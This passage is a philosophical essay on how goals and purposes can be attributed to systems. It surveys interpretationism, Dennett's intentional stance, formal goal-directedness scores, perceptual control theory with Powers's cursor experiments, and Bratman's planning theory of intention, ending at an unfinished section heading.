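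He lists six constraints, two of which matter most for goals. The Rationalization Principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. In Lewis's decision-theoretic version, the way Karl actually moves at a given time should have the highest expected utility of all the ways he could move, according to the beliefs and desires we ascribe to him. The Principle of Charity requires that Karl believe and desire what he ought to, which in practice means what we would have believed and desired in his place. More exactly, a single method of learning from evidence should yield our beliefs from our evidence and Karl's from his, and a single set of basic values should yield our desires given our beliefs and Karl's given his. Lewis asks only for an approximate match, because Karl's upbringing may have given him different tastes, such as a liking for raw eel.

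The two constraints have to be used together. The Rationalization Principle alone would allow the observer to say that the alchemist wants hot lead, because that desire fits what he does at the furnace every morning. The Principle of Charity counts against this interpretation, because hardly anyone wants hot lead for its own sake. But many people would like gold, and someone brought up on alchemical books might well believe that he could get it by heating lead. The observer therefore has a principled reason to treat the heating as a means, which she lacked when she was only summarising choices. This reason depends, however, on the alchemist being like her. Lewis concedes in his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) that he had stated the problem too individualistically, by considering the facts about Karl apart from others of his kind.

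Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that decision theory cannot do what Davidson and Lewis ask of it. An interpreter who relies on the existing theorems will either fail to single out the correct interpretation, be unable to interpret ordinary people, or need information she could not have. Davidson and Lewis relied on a theorem for Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which the same preferences can fit two different sets of beliefs. Ordinary people often choose in ways that no utility function fits, as Allais's gambles show. And a preference for tea over coffee is already a state of mind, so an interpreter who knows only how someone's body moves still has to work out what that person prefers. Charity may not help the interpreter choose either, since three interpreters with different values will each find a different interpretation the most charitable.

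Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume that there is a fact about what the agent believes and desires, and that a successful interpreter must find it. Lewis accepted that the physical facts might not fully determine what an agent believes and wants, and held that whatever they leave open is indeterminate. Someone who agrees with Lewis can accept more than one correct interpretation, but then has to explain why any of them describes something real.

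### More than a convenient fiction

Dennett sometimes wrote as if nothing really had beliefs or desires. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote a passage in which he sketches a growing consensus that "strictly speaking, ontologically speaking, there are no such things as beliefs" or desires, although in practice we can't do without the words. On that view, an alchemist's desire for gold would be no more real than lightning's desire for the ground.

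The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar point by imagining Martians so intelligent that they can predict everything we do from physics alone, as an engineer can predict a thermostat. If they have no need to think of us as having beliefs, perhaps our beliefs exist only for observers who can't predict us that way.

Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. He could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and the market would have responded in the same way. Martians who do not see this have missed a real regularity. In another example, a human overhears Mrs Gardner's husband tell her he is bringing his boss home to dinner, and hears her ask him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour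 with two people and a bottle of wine in it. A Martian can predict this too, but only by tracing the car through every junction and near-collision on the way, so the human's success would look like magic to him.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives a more exact criterion. Data contain a pattern if they can be described in less space than it takes to list them item by item. Listing the dots in a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the dots alternate between ten black and ten white with a few exceptions, giving the rule and the exceptions takes far fewer bits. If the dots are random, no description is shorter than the list. A pattern exists whether or not anyone has found the shorter description.

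Dennett thinks that desires are real in this sense, and his example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, someone could build a pattern of cells that plays chess. To predict its next move from the rule, you would have to calculate the states of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. You could instead look for White's best move, which you might manage in your head. This would sometimes give the wrong answer, because the program might play badly, but it would take far less calculation. Someone could know the physics of this world completely, with nothing hidden from them, and still not notice that the pattern was playing chess.

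Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires are real only if the brain contains structures that correspond to them. Dennett replies that the regularity in behaviour exists whether or not the brain contains a matching one. This seems right, but his criterion is easy to satisfy, since any saving in description length makes a pattern real and the same data can contain many patterns. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter criterion, which requires that a short program be able to compute the interpretation connecting the physical system to the pattern. This would rule out interpretations that fit only through a very contrived translation.

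### An imagined environment with a success signal

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) give a mathematical version of the intentional stance that leaves out the requirement of good prediction, which can show how much that requirement contributes. They ask only which goals and beliefs are consistent with what a system does. They assume that the observer knows the system's whole policy, meaning the action it would take, or the probability of each action, after any sequence of inputs and actions.

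The observer then imagines an environment for the system. At each step, the environment receives the system's action and returns a sensor reading. It also produces a signal, hidden from the system, that indicates whether the system has succeeded. The observer ascribes to the system the goal of maximising the probability that it succeeds at least once. McGregor and colleagues count the attribution as permissible if no other policy would do better than the system's own in the imagined environment.

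The imagined environment represents the system's beliefs as well as its goal, and it need not resemble the real one. For example, the observer can imagine a world where each heating has a small chance of turning lead into gold, and where success means getting gold. Lighting the furnace every morning is an optimal policy in that world, so the observer may attribute this belief and goal to the alchemist even though real lead never turns into gold.

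Every system has at least one permissible attribution, because the observer can imagine an environment where success is equally likely whatever the system does, and in that environment every policy is optimal. We therefore learn nothing about a system from the fact that it has a permissible attribution.

We might try to exclude such trivial cases by requiring the system's policy to be the only optimal one, so that the attribution specifies exactly what the system will do. McGregor and colleagues prove that a system can meet this requirement if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it never acts at random. If a system tosses a coin to choose between two policies, its chance of success is the average of theirs. At least one of the two policies therefore does at least as well as the system, so the system's own policy cannot be the only optimal one.

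To see why every deterministic system qualifies, suppose the alchemist lights his furnace every morning. The observer imagines a world where each lighting has an even chance of bringing success, but a single missed morning rules out any later success. If he never misses, he is certain to succeed eventually. If he first misses on the third morning, he has had only two chances, and his probability of success is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Any departure from his actual policy lowers that probability. The same construction works for more complicated systems, provided that the imagined environment can produce every sequence of inputs. It also works for Dennett's lectern, with staying put in place of lighting the furnace.

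McGregor and colleagues therefore doubt that we can separate agents from other things by asking whether something's behaviour is optimal for some goal. They prove the theorems in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). They also acknowledge that their framework cannot rank one permissible attribution as better or more natural than another. It would rarely help to explain someone's behaviour by saying that he believes he will fail unless he does exactly what he does. Dennett rejects such an explanation because you have to know the behaviour already to construct it.

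The framework also yields a rule for how the ascribed beliefs should change as the system acts. The usual rule is Bayes' theorem, applied to what the system has done and sensed. McGregor and colleagues show that if an attribution is permissible now, it will remain permissible after an update that also assumes that success has not yet occurred, even if it has. They call this "value-laden filtering", because the goal affects the beliefs. (Filtering is the engineers' word for keeping track of something hidden from a stream of readings.)

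Here is their example, with numbers filled in. A system's goal is to succeed at least once in two steps. On the first step, it has a 90% chance of succeeding and moving to situation X. Otherwise it moves to situation Y without succeeding. It can't tell the two apart. In X it would succeed a second time by doing A, and in Y it would succeed for the first time by doing B. An observer who updated the system's imputed beliefs in the usual way would describe it as 90% confident that it is in X, and might expect it to do A. But doing B guarantees at least one success, while doing A gives only a 90% chance of one, so the optimal system does B. In value-laden filtering, the observer updates the system's imputed beliefs as if it has not succeeded yet. This rules out X, so the observer describes the system as certain that it is in Y.

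She can use the ordinary rule if she changes the imagined environment so that success can occur only once. The system is then 90% confident that it is in X, where it has nothing left to gain, and it still does B. The same behaviour is therefore consistent both with the system being sure it is in Y and with it thinking Y is unlikely.

These results can fail for systems with limited abilities. A standard example is an absent-minded driver who can't remember which exits he has passed. His best policy is to turn off at random, and no beliefs that update by value-laden filtering fit this policy. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) sets a stricter condition. Each of the system's internal states must stand for a belief, and the system must move from one state to the next as Bayes' theorem requires. Even then, the beliefs only have to be consistent with each other, and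 can be wrong about the world.

### Scoring a mouse

Another way to make the intentional stance precise is to measure how much an ascribed goal improves our predictions. Laurent Orseau and colleagues did something similar in *Agents and devices* (2018). They used Bayes' theorem to compare the probability that a system is an agent pursuing some goal, with occasional random moves, with the probability that it is merely a device. They gave simpler goals a higher prior probability. Their method resembles inverse reinforcement learning, where a program infers a goal from behaviour, but they also tested whether the system had a goal at all.

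MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) define a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. A system is goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that we can predict its choices well by supposing that it is optimising that function, even if it does so poorly. For each average utility the system could achieve, they construct a model that achieves the same average and is otherwise as random as possible, so that it adds no other assumptions about the system. The score is the best model's accuracy minus the accuracy of random guessing.

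In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end. It can tell where the cheese is, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The utility function assigns +1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it. For a single choice like this, each model makes the probability of a move proportional to e raised to the power of β times the move's utility, so

P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β).

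β is the rationality parameter. The model moves at random when β is zero and goes to the cheese more reliably as β grows. The best model of this mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, which requires e^(2β) = 0.8/0.2 = 4, so β = ln 2.

Accuracy is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the mouse did. For the best model this is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50,

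and for random guessing it is log 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. The highest possible score in this setting is 0.69, for a mouse that always goes to the cheese.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Best β | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always | infinite | 0.69 |
| 80% | log 2 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −log 2 | 0.19 |
| Never | minus infinity | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that the mouse is pursuing the goal rather than moving at random. Because the score is an average of logarithms, the scores for separate runs add up. After ten runs the total would be about 1.9 on average, so the mouse's behaviour would be about seven times as probable under the model as under random guessing.

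The score does not depend on the scale of the utility function, and it is zero for any outcome that the system cannot affect. As the table shows, avoiding the cheese also counts the same as seeking it. MacDermott and colleagues note that they could make the score negative for a system that does worse than chance, but they leave it unsigned for simplicity. An observer would need the sign to tell whether the mouse is seeking the cheese or avoiding it.

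An observer who does not know which utility function to test can test a class of them and take the highest score. But if the class includes every function of the system's own actions, every deterministic system gets the maximum score, because one of the functions will reward exactly what it does. McGregor and colleagues found the same difficulty, which would give the lectern a goal again. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by considering only utility functions over things other than the system's actions, such as where the mouse ends up.

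MacDermott and colleagues also tested the score on a small grid with a cliff along the top row. They calculated the best policies for reaching a goal region of one to four squares. As the region grew, the score for the actual goal fell, because success at an easier goal is weaker evidence that the system was trying. But the best score they found by searching over utility functions stayed high. The policies went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares fitted them better than the broader goal the system had been given.

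### This cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think this problem is unavoidable. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and whether it wants to eat the cheese now or claim it and eat it later. We can add a condition to any description of a goal and then ask whether the system is pursuing the longer or the shorter version. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. The score also depends on what the model leaves out. For example, a mouse could look for cheese in a grid that has none without scoring above zero.

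A theorem in MacDermott and colleagues' paper makes the problem worse. If a system can influence one thing only through another, its score for the intermediate thing is at least as high as for the final one. They consider this useful because it lets us find evidence of long-term goals without waiting for the long term. But suppose that heating lead did sometimes produce gold. The alchemist could influence whether he got gold only by heating the lead, so his score for hot lead could never be lower than his score for gold. An observer could not identify his end by picking the higher score.

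A defender of the intentional stance can reply that many of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions are about what the mouse would do in other situations. If we swap the cheese for another piece and the mouse still goes to it, it does not want that particular piece. If it ignores the cheese after a large meal, hunger was probably why it went there before. These goals predict the same behaviour in the original corridor, but the observer can compare them in situations where their predictions differ. MacDermott and colleagues similarly suggest that changes in behaviour under interventions might distinguish true goals from ones that only happen to fit.

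Sometimes no test could distinguish two descriptions of a goal, and Dennett would then say that there is nothing further to find out. He imagines a diner who asks for baked beans and hears the waiter reply, "Yes sir. How many?" The diner wanted beans, but no particular number. Unlike mice, people often have to put their desires into words that are more precise than the desires themselves, and this can make us think that every desire is precise.

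Dennett also expects the range of reasonable interpretations to shrink as systems become more complicated. A simple thermostat could just as well control the water in a tank, so we have little reason to say that it has beliefs about heat. If we gave it eyes that can recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer, it would be very hard to imagine it doing anything but keeping rooms warm. The mouse in the example makes one choice between two directions, so it is much closer to the simple thermostat than to a real mouse.

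These replies are good, but they require the observer to know about far more behaviour than first suggested the goal, and to accept that some questions about what a system wants have no answer. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that we cannot tell from a score of 0.19 which description of the mouse's goal is correct. The score is still objective, because two observers who agree on the utility function and the possible moves will calculate the same number for the same mouse.

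### What the observer contributes

On this view, the observer decides whether to treat something as an agent. Dennett says the observer is free to make this choice, but that the facts about how well the resulting predictions turn out are "perfectly objective". The observer also supplies a standard of what is reasonable to believe and want, and chooses the outcomes that a goal can refer to, so an observer who has never heard of gold can't ascribe a desire for it.

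In the formal versions, the observer also supplies the criterion of success. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C. The physics of the thermostat and the room determines which temperatures occur, and the observer adds that temperatures in this range are good, perhaps because she designed the thermostat. Virgo and colleagues say that the norms and beliefs she ascribes "belong to the observer as much as to the agent itself", and that another observer might ascribe different ones.

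Davidson thought such differences harmless. He compared two equally good interpretations of a person to the same temperature given in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Dennett thinks that such interpretations can differ in substance. In *Real Patterns* he imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who each interpret a woman called Ella differently. Both predict her well, but they make mistakes on different occasions. Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can treat it as one of the errors he expected to make, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Over the long run, the two may do equally well.

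Dennett concludes that there may then be no deeper fact about which interpretation gives Ella's real beliefs and desires. The choice between them depends on what the observer needs, such as how many errors she can tolerate and how much calculation she is willing to do. Suppose the alchemist sells some of his lead every few months. One observer may treat the sales as lapses in a life devoted to making gold. Another may say that he wants a comfortable life and heats lead because he expects it to make him rich. If both predict him equally well, then on Dennett's view neither has grounds to say the other is wrong.

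## The view that a purpose is a standard held inside the system

Early in the seventeenth century, the inventor Cornelis Drebbel built a furnace that kept its fire at whatever temperature he wanted. An observer could look for the goal that best predicts the furnace's behaviour. Control theorists, who study systems that correct themselves, would look inside the furnace for the setting it compares with the fire's temperature. On their view, that setting is the furnace's purpose, and an observer who ascribes some other goal is wrong even if she predicts the furnace's behaviour well.

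### Purpose as feedback

This view came out of wartime engineering. According to *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of self-correcting machines, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow developed systems for aiming anti-aircraft guns. They realised that a machine could do a human gunner's job only if it, like the gunner, was directed at a goal. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they set out to make purpose a respectable scientific concept again.

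In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called an object's behaviour purposeful if the object supplies the energy for the behaviour and the behaviour "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation", in time or space, with some other object or event.

They admitted that "may be interpreted" sounds vague, but they thought that the purpose of a voluntary act was "a physiological fact". Someone who decides to drink from a glass of water selects the goal of getting the glass to his mouth, not which muscles to contract or in what order. They thought that some machines, such as a target-seeking torpedo, also had purposes of their own. They thought a clock did not, even though its maker had a purpose in building it, because its movement does not tend towards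 any final condition.

Negative feedback guides the torpedo, which means that signals about the system's distance from its goal correct its behaviour. If the torpedo drifts to the left of the ship, it steers right. Rosenblueth and his colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour that feedback guides in this way. A snake's strike at a frog did not qualify, because it is over before the snake could correct it by sight. They also used feedback to explain a symptom of damage to the cerebellum. When patients with this damage lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, much as a badly adjusted machine overshoots a moving target on one side and then the other.

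### Whose purpose is it?

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor attacked almost every part of this account. The 1943 paper had defined behaviour as any change in a thing with respect to its surroundings. Taylor pointed out that a motionless object would then be behaving whenever other things moved around it. He also noted that two things are correlated, in the ordinary sense, if they stand in some mutual relationship, so defining goals by correlation makes them far too easy to find. A car that runs out of petrol beside a barn has reached a definite relation to the barn. We would deny that the barn was its goal, but only because we know what drivers usually want. Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

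In 1950 the journal Philosophy of Science printed his criticism, a reply and his rejoinder in a single issue. In the reply, *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that he seemed to object to almost everything in their earlier paper. They asked readers to imagine a car following a man along a road in order to run him down. They then asked what important difference it would make to our analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls were steering the car instead of a driver.

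This is a good reply to anyone who thinks machines cannot have purposes. The car would swerve the same way in either case, and the man would have to do the same things to escape. But it does not help with the barn, because Rosenblueth and Wiener supply the car's purpose when they describe the case. Someone who saw the chase without their description might think the car was herding the man towards a bridge.

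In his rejoinder, Taylor remarked that we infer purposes from behaviour only when they belong to someone else. An agent need not watch himself to find out what he is trying to do. Before he started the engine, the driver knew that he meant to run the man down. On Taylor's account, purposive behaviour comes from a desire and a belief, perhaps tacit, that the behaviour will help to satisfy it. If he is right about the driver, the purpose existed before there was any behaviour to interpret, so having a purpose cannot consist in behaving in a way that "may be interpreted as directed to a goal".

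### Describing control from the inside

Control theorists later also moved the purpose inside the system, though they did not equate it with a desire. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) tried to explain why cybernetics, Wiener's science of control and communication, had not transformed psychology as its founders expected. One blunder he listed was a failure to describe control "from the behaving system's point of view".

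An engineer designs a thermostat to control a room's temperature, but the thermostat can respond only to the temperature at its sensor. If she places the sensor well, the two temperatures agree, and saying that the thermostat controls the room's temperature causes no confusion. No one places an animal's senses to suit an observer, so what the observer measures may not be what the animal controls. Powers concluded that control systems control what they sense, and he founded perceptual control theory on this idea.

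A control system acts to keep what it senses at a particular level, called its reference value. Wiener's diagram of a control system shows this value entering from outside along an arrow labelled "input", because engineers build machines for people who will set the value with a dial. Psychologists mistook the arrow for a stimulus. Powers argued that in an animal, processes inside the organism set the reference value, and that "another name for a natural reference signal is purpose".

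Experimenters also confused their own standard with the subject's. A psychologist asks someone to keep a pointer on a mark and records any gap between the two as an error. But a pilot may hold the artificial horizon above its mark because she wants to lose height. By the psychologist's standard that gap is an error, even though the pilot intends it.

In *The Study of Living Control Systems*, Marken describes how the system turns what it senses into an internal signal and subtracts this signal from the reference value. It amplifies the difference into an action, and the action changes what it senses. Anything else that affects what it senses is a disturbance. All of this happens at once, so we have to solve the equations for the system and its environment together.

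Take a thermostat set to 20 °C, and measure its heating by the number of degrees it adds to the room:

sensed temperature = heating + outside temperature

heating = 50 × (20 − sensed temperature).

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

sensed temperature = (1000 + outside temperature) / 51.

When it is 10 °C outside, the heating adds 9.8 degrees and the room is at 19.8 °C. When it is 0 °C outside, the heating adds 19.6 degrees and the room is at 19.6 °C. A 10-degree fall outside therefore cools the room by only about 0.2 degrees.

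An observer who recorded only the weather and the heating would find that the heating rises almost exactly as much as the outside temperature falls. She might take this for a law about how the thermostat responds to cold. But the thermostat has no sensor outside, and the "law" depends mostly on the room:

| After a 10-degree fall outside | Room cools by | Heating rises by |
|---|---|---|
| Original thermostat and room | 0.2 | 9.8 |
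| Thermostat twice as sensitive (100 in place of 50) | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| Original thermostat, heating half as effective | 0.4 | 19.2 |

Making the thermostat twice as sensitive hardly changes how much the heating rises, while a draught that wastes half the heat roughly doubles the rise. Powers called this the behavioural illusion and thought it had misled many psychologists. He gives the example of a bird with eyes fixed in its head, which turns its head to follow a bug. The geometry of seeing makes the head match the bug's movement precisely, even if the connection between the bird's eyes and its neck is quite irregular.

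### Testing for the controlled variable

If a control system's actions mostly reflect its surroundings, an observer needs another way to find out what it is controlling. Marken starts from William James's example of iron filings moving towards a magnet and Romeo moving towards Juliet. A card in front of the magnet stops the filings, but Romeo climbs a wall to reach Juliet. The 1943 paper had relied on behaviour being directed at a goal, and Marken objects that this is also true of the filings.

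An observer can use the test for the controlled variable to find out what a system is controlling. She guesses the variable and calculates how much a disturbance would change it if the system did nothing. Then she applies the disturbance. If the variable changes as much as she calculated, the system is not controlling it. If the system cancels most of the effect, she keeps her guess and checks that the system can sense the variable, by blocking its view of the variable and seeing whether control stops.

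Suppose she guesses that the thermostat controls the temperature of the room. The cold weather supports her guess, since the room cooled by only 0.2 degrees instead of the expected 10. Next she puts a lamp beside the sensor, which keeps it 5 degrees warmer than the rest of the room. With the outside temperature at zero, the sensor settles at 19.7 °C and the rest of the room at 14.7 °C. The thermostat kept the sensor near the set temperature while the room got cold, so it was controlling the temperature at the sensor rather than that of the whole room.

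The test can also separate what an animal controls from the benefit it gets. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that rise and sink during the day. Experiments with artificial light can show that they are keeping the light around them roughly constant. Wright thought the benefit was a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks it is more likely something else linked to light, such as avoiding predators. Either way, plankton in a tank with a lamp would still adjust their depth to the light and might lose the benefit, just as the room lost its warmth.

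This view can also be used to distinguish holding a level from getting as much as possible. Powers considers a rat that gets a food pellet after a set number of lever presses. Suppose it controls its intake at 60 pellets an hour. If each pellet takes ten presses, it has to press 600 times an hour, and if each takes twenty, 1,200 times. If the experimenter goes back to ten presses and adds 20 free pellets an hour, the rat should slow to 400 presses an hour, and with 60 free pellets it should stop. A rat that wanted as many pellets as it could get would keep pressing. Powers reports that real animals behave like the rat that controls its intake. They press faster when each pellet takes more presses, up to a point, and slow down when they get free food.

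### Four cursors and a stick

Powers demonstrated the test on people. His subjects used a stick to move a short bar of light, the cursor, up and down a screen. A computer added a slowly changing random number to the cursor's position, which the subjects could detect only through its effect on the cursor.

In the first experiment, he asked subjects to keep the cursor level with the middle of the screen for a minute. Practised subjects kept it there to within about 2% of the full scale, moving the stick in almost a mirror image of the random number. Across his experiments, the correlation between the disturbance and the stick was usually above 0.99, while the correlation between the cursor and the stick was usually below 0.1. A psychologist looking for the stimulus behind the movements would therefore dismiss the cursor, although it was the subjects' only possible source of information about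 how to move.

In the second experiment, Powers let the subjects choose where to hold the cursor, and they held it just as steadily. The equipment was the same, so the difference in where the cursor stayed must have come from the subjects. In another experiment, he changed the connection between stick and cursor so that the same movement had up to three times as much effect near the edges of the screen as in the middle. Most subjects didn't notice the change. Their hand movements changed, but the cursor stayed as steady as before.

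The fifth experiment comes closest to the problem of ascribing goals. The screen showed four cursors, each with its own random disturbance. The stick moved all of them at once, the first and third in one direction and the second and fourth in the other. Each subject picked one cursor and held it steady. Since every stick movement affected all four, an observer could not tell from those movements alone which cursor the subject had picked.

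To find out, Powers calculated how much each cursor should have varied if the stick and the disturbance were unrelated, and compared this with how much it actually varied. He expressed the result as a stability factor, which is zero if the cursor varies as much as expected and more negative the steadier it is. The chosen cursor typically scored between −4 and −9. The others scored between −1 and +1 in short runs, and close to zero in runs of ten minutes. When he covered the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard, the subject lost control of it, but covering the others made no difference.

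This improves on asking which goal best fits what someone does. All four goals involve the same stick, but under independent disturbances they require different movements. The observer still cannot tell two goals apart if no available disturbance separates them, as with the temperatures of the room and the sensor before they brought in a lamp.

The observer also has to think of the right variable. In the last experiment, Powers asked subjects to hold constant some aspect of the display other than the position of one cursor. They might keep the first and fourth cursors level with each other while both moved up and down, or keep three cursors in a straight line. He counted at least 16 things a subject could control with the stick, though only one at a time. An observer who tested only the positions of the four cursors would find none of them steady, and might conclude that the subject was moving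 the stick at random.

### The robot that shoots at blue things

The essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a hypothetical robot with a camera and a laser. It moves forward, scans the scene with its camera, fires at any area where the blue in the image passes a threshold, and then continues. Anyone watching would say it was trying to rid the world of blue objects.

Suppose an observer tests this guess by putting a blue box in front of the robot. The robot destroys the box, and the number of blue objects returns to zero. This result fits the guess, but it also fits the guess that the robot controls the amount of blue in its camera image. To distinguish the two, she can fit the robot with the colour-inverting lens from the essay. The robot then ignores a blue box and shoots a yellow one. It does nothing to cancel an increase in blue objects, so it was not controlling their number. The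 blue in its image still disappears when it fires, as the second guess predicts.

The essay's other example is stronger evidence against the second guess. A grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object. The robot ignores the projector and fires at the hologram, which has no effect, so the blue stays in its camera image. It would do the same if we gave it human-level intelligence in a separate module and taught it how projectors work, because the program that fires the laser would not have changed. The essay concludes that the robot was never minimising anything, and calls it "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer".

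A control theorist can reply that a thermostat executes a program too. A simple one switches the heating on whenever the temperature it senses falls below a threshold. If the boiler broke, the thermostat would keep doing this, and we would say it was failing to control the temperature, but we would not infer that it had never controlled it. The robot's rule has the same form. When its lasers destroy blue objects, firing reduces the blue in its image, so the robot is a crude control system. When it fires at the hologram, what it senses does not change, so there is no feedback and the robot is only responding to a stimulus.

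The reply seems right, but it shows that the view is ambiguous. If a system's purpose is whatever it controls, the robot loses its purpose in front of a hologram, although nothing inside it has changed. If its purpose is its reference value, the robot keeps its purpose, but the disturbance test can miss real purposes, including impossible ones such as turning lead into gold by heating it. The observer would then have to read the robot's program, and a reference value in an animal's brain or a goal in a neural network cannot be read so easily. Even in the program, the threshold is only a number that triggers the laser. It counts as a level to be held because firing usually brings the blue back below it, which depends on the robot's usual surroundings.

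### Marbles, thermostats and wills

A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom from many directions and after many disturbances, yet hardly anyone thinks that it has a goal. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem and argues that adding further conditions does not solve it. The philosopher Ernest Nagel suggested that independent variables must govern a goal-directed system, but they also govern a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. Requiring two independent forces that restore the system to its goal does not help either, because gravity and magnetism both return a steel pendulum hanging above a magnet to its lowest point. Bedau thinks that such attempts fail because they try to define goals without mentioning value.

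Powers's test does better than these conditions because of its last step. We can cover a cursor or insulate a thermostat's sensor, but the marble has no sensor to block and no part that compares its position with a setting. This step therefore excludes marbles and pendulums, though not thermostats. Its drawback is that it requires a certain kind of mechanism as well as a certain kind of behaviour.

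Some people will reject any account on which a thermostat has a purpose. Powers partly answers them by saying that the user sets a thermostat's reference value, while an organism sets its own. However, once someone has turned the dial, the thermostat holds 20 °C exactly as it would if it had set the value itself. The subjects in his first experiment also took their reference value from someone else, though he had to persuade them and they could have refused. A control theorist may prefer to accept that the thermostat has a purpose in the limited sense that it has a standard and acts to close the gap between that standard and what it senses. This distinguishes a thermostat from a clock, but it is much less than we usually mean when we say that the alchemist has a purpose.

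Some purposes are also hard to see as levels to be held. People try to finish novels and win elections, and stop when they have succeeded. The biologist Ernst Mayr, whose views Okasha describes, thought a goal-directed process is essentially one that an evolved program guides to an endpoint, such as a salmon's arrival in the stream where it hatched. He thought feedback often makes such a process more precise but does not make it goal-directed.

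Control theorists can apply the idea of a level quite broadly. The salmon may be reducing its distance from the stream to zero, much as Marken describes Romeo controlling his distance from Juliet. A reference value can also be a changing pattern. In one of Powers's experiments, subjects moved the cursor in a slow rhythm and kept the rhythm going despite disturbances. In perceptual control theory, control systems also form a hierarchy, in which higher systems set reference values for lower ones. A novelist's aim of finishing her book might thus set how many pages she tries to write today.

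This view fits other purposes less well. Someone who wants as much money as possible has no target amount, and unlike the rat given free pellets, she would not work less if given money. We could say she has a reference value too high for her to reach, but then she would be holding nothing steady that we could find with the test.

People also act to bring about things they will never sense. Suppose a woman makes a will so that her daughter will have the house after she dies. She can see the signed document, but if she learned that it was invalid, she would have another drawn up. A control theorist might say that she controls a more complicated perception, that of having provided for her daughter. But a forged letter from her lawyer could give her that perception, and her daughter would still not get the house. She would regard the forgery as cheating her, whereas the thermostat responds to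 a lamp beside its sensor just as it does to a warm room.

Still, a control system contains a measure of how far it is from its standard, which an imputed preference does not provide. When the fuel in Drebbel's furnace runs low, the gap between the fire's heat and the setting grows, whether or not anyone is watching. But the furnace cannot reconsider the setting. If Drebbel had given up on making gold, the furnace would have kept the same heat until he changed the setting or let the fire go out.

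## The view that a purpose is an end the agent has adopted

Some philosophers of action think that an agent has a purpose only if it has committed itself to an end. Wanting something is not enough on their view, and neither is reliably acting to bring it about. For example, an alchemist who runs out of money can decide that gold is not worth the trouble, or decide to carry on and borrow money for more lead. His furnace can't make either decision, so on this view it has no purpose of its own.

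### Settling what to do

Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, treats an intention as part of a plan, usually an incomplete one. Unlike a desire, an intention settles what to do. Suppose the alchemist wants to spend the spring making gold but also wants to spend it with his brother in Prague. He can want both and weigh them for months without any fault in his reasoning. Once he decides to spend the spring at the furnace, the question is closed unless something new comes up.

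The decision also gives him problems to solve, such as where to buy enough lead. It rules out some options too, so he need not consider letting the workshop in April, however good the rent. The later essay *Rational Planning Agency* connects these roles with our limited resources. Someone who reconsidered every decision each morning would have little time left to act on them.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* lists some of the demands that plans make on this account. Someone who has adopted a plan needs a special reason to give it up and has to fill in the details when the time comes. He must be able to carry out all his plans together, and they must make sense given his beliefs about the world. Bratman regards these as demands of rationality, so a person who ignores them is reasoning badly about what to do.

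An observer can look for this kind of commitment in how someone responds to obstacles and in which options he stops considering. Suppose a man has settled on making gold, while his neighbour lights his own furnace every morning only because it seems the most attractive thing to do. If the lead merchant closes, the man with the plan has a problem and will look for another merchant, while his neighbour may just find something else attractive. These roles don't require a human planner, so a machine whose plans worked in the same way would apparently have intentions too.

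It is less clear how much reflection an adopted end requires. Butterfill's *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (2001) describes a woman who sees the last bus about to leave and starts running. She may not know whether she is running to reach the bus in time or so that the driver will see her and wait. She has a purpose, but she is not aware of her reasons as reasons. Butterfill thinks that infants, dogs and rats act purposively in this way, and that actions that involve awareness of one's reasons are of a different kind. Requiring this awareness for adopting an end seems too strict, because the woman would then not have adopted the end of catching the bus.

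### Could you ever fail to take the means?

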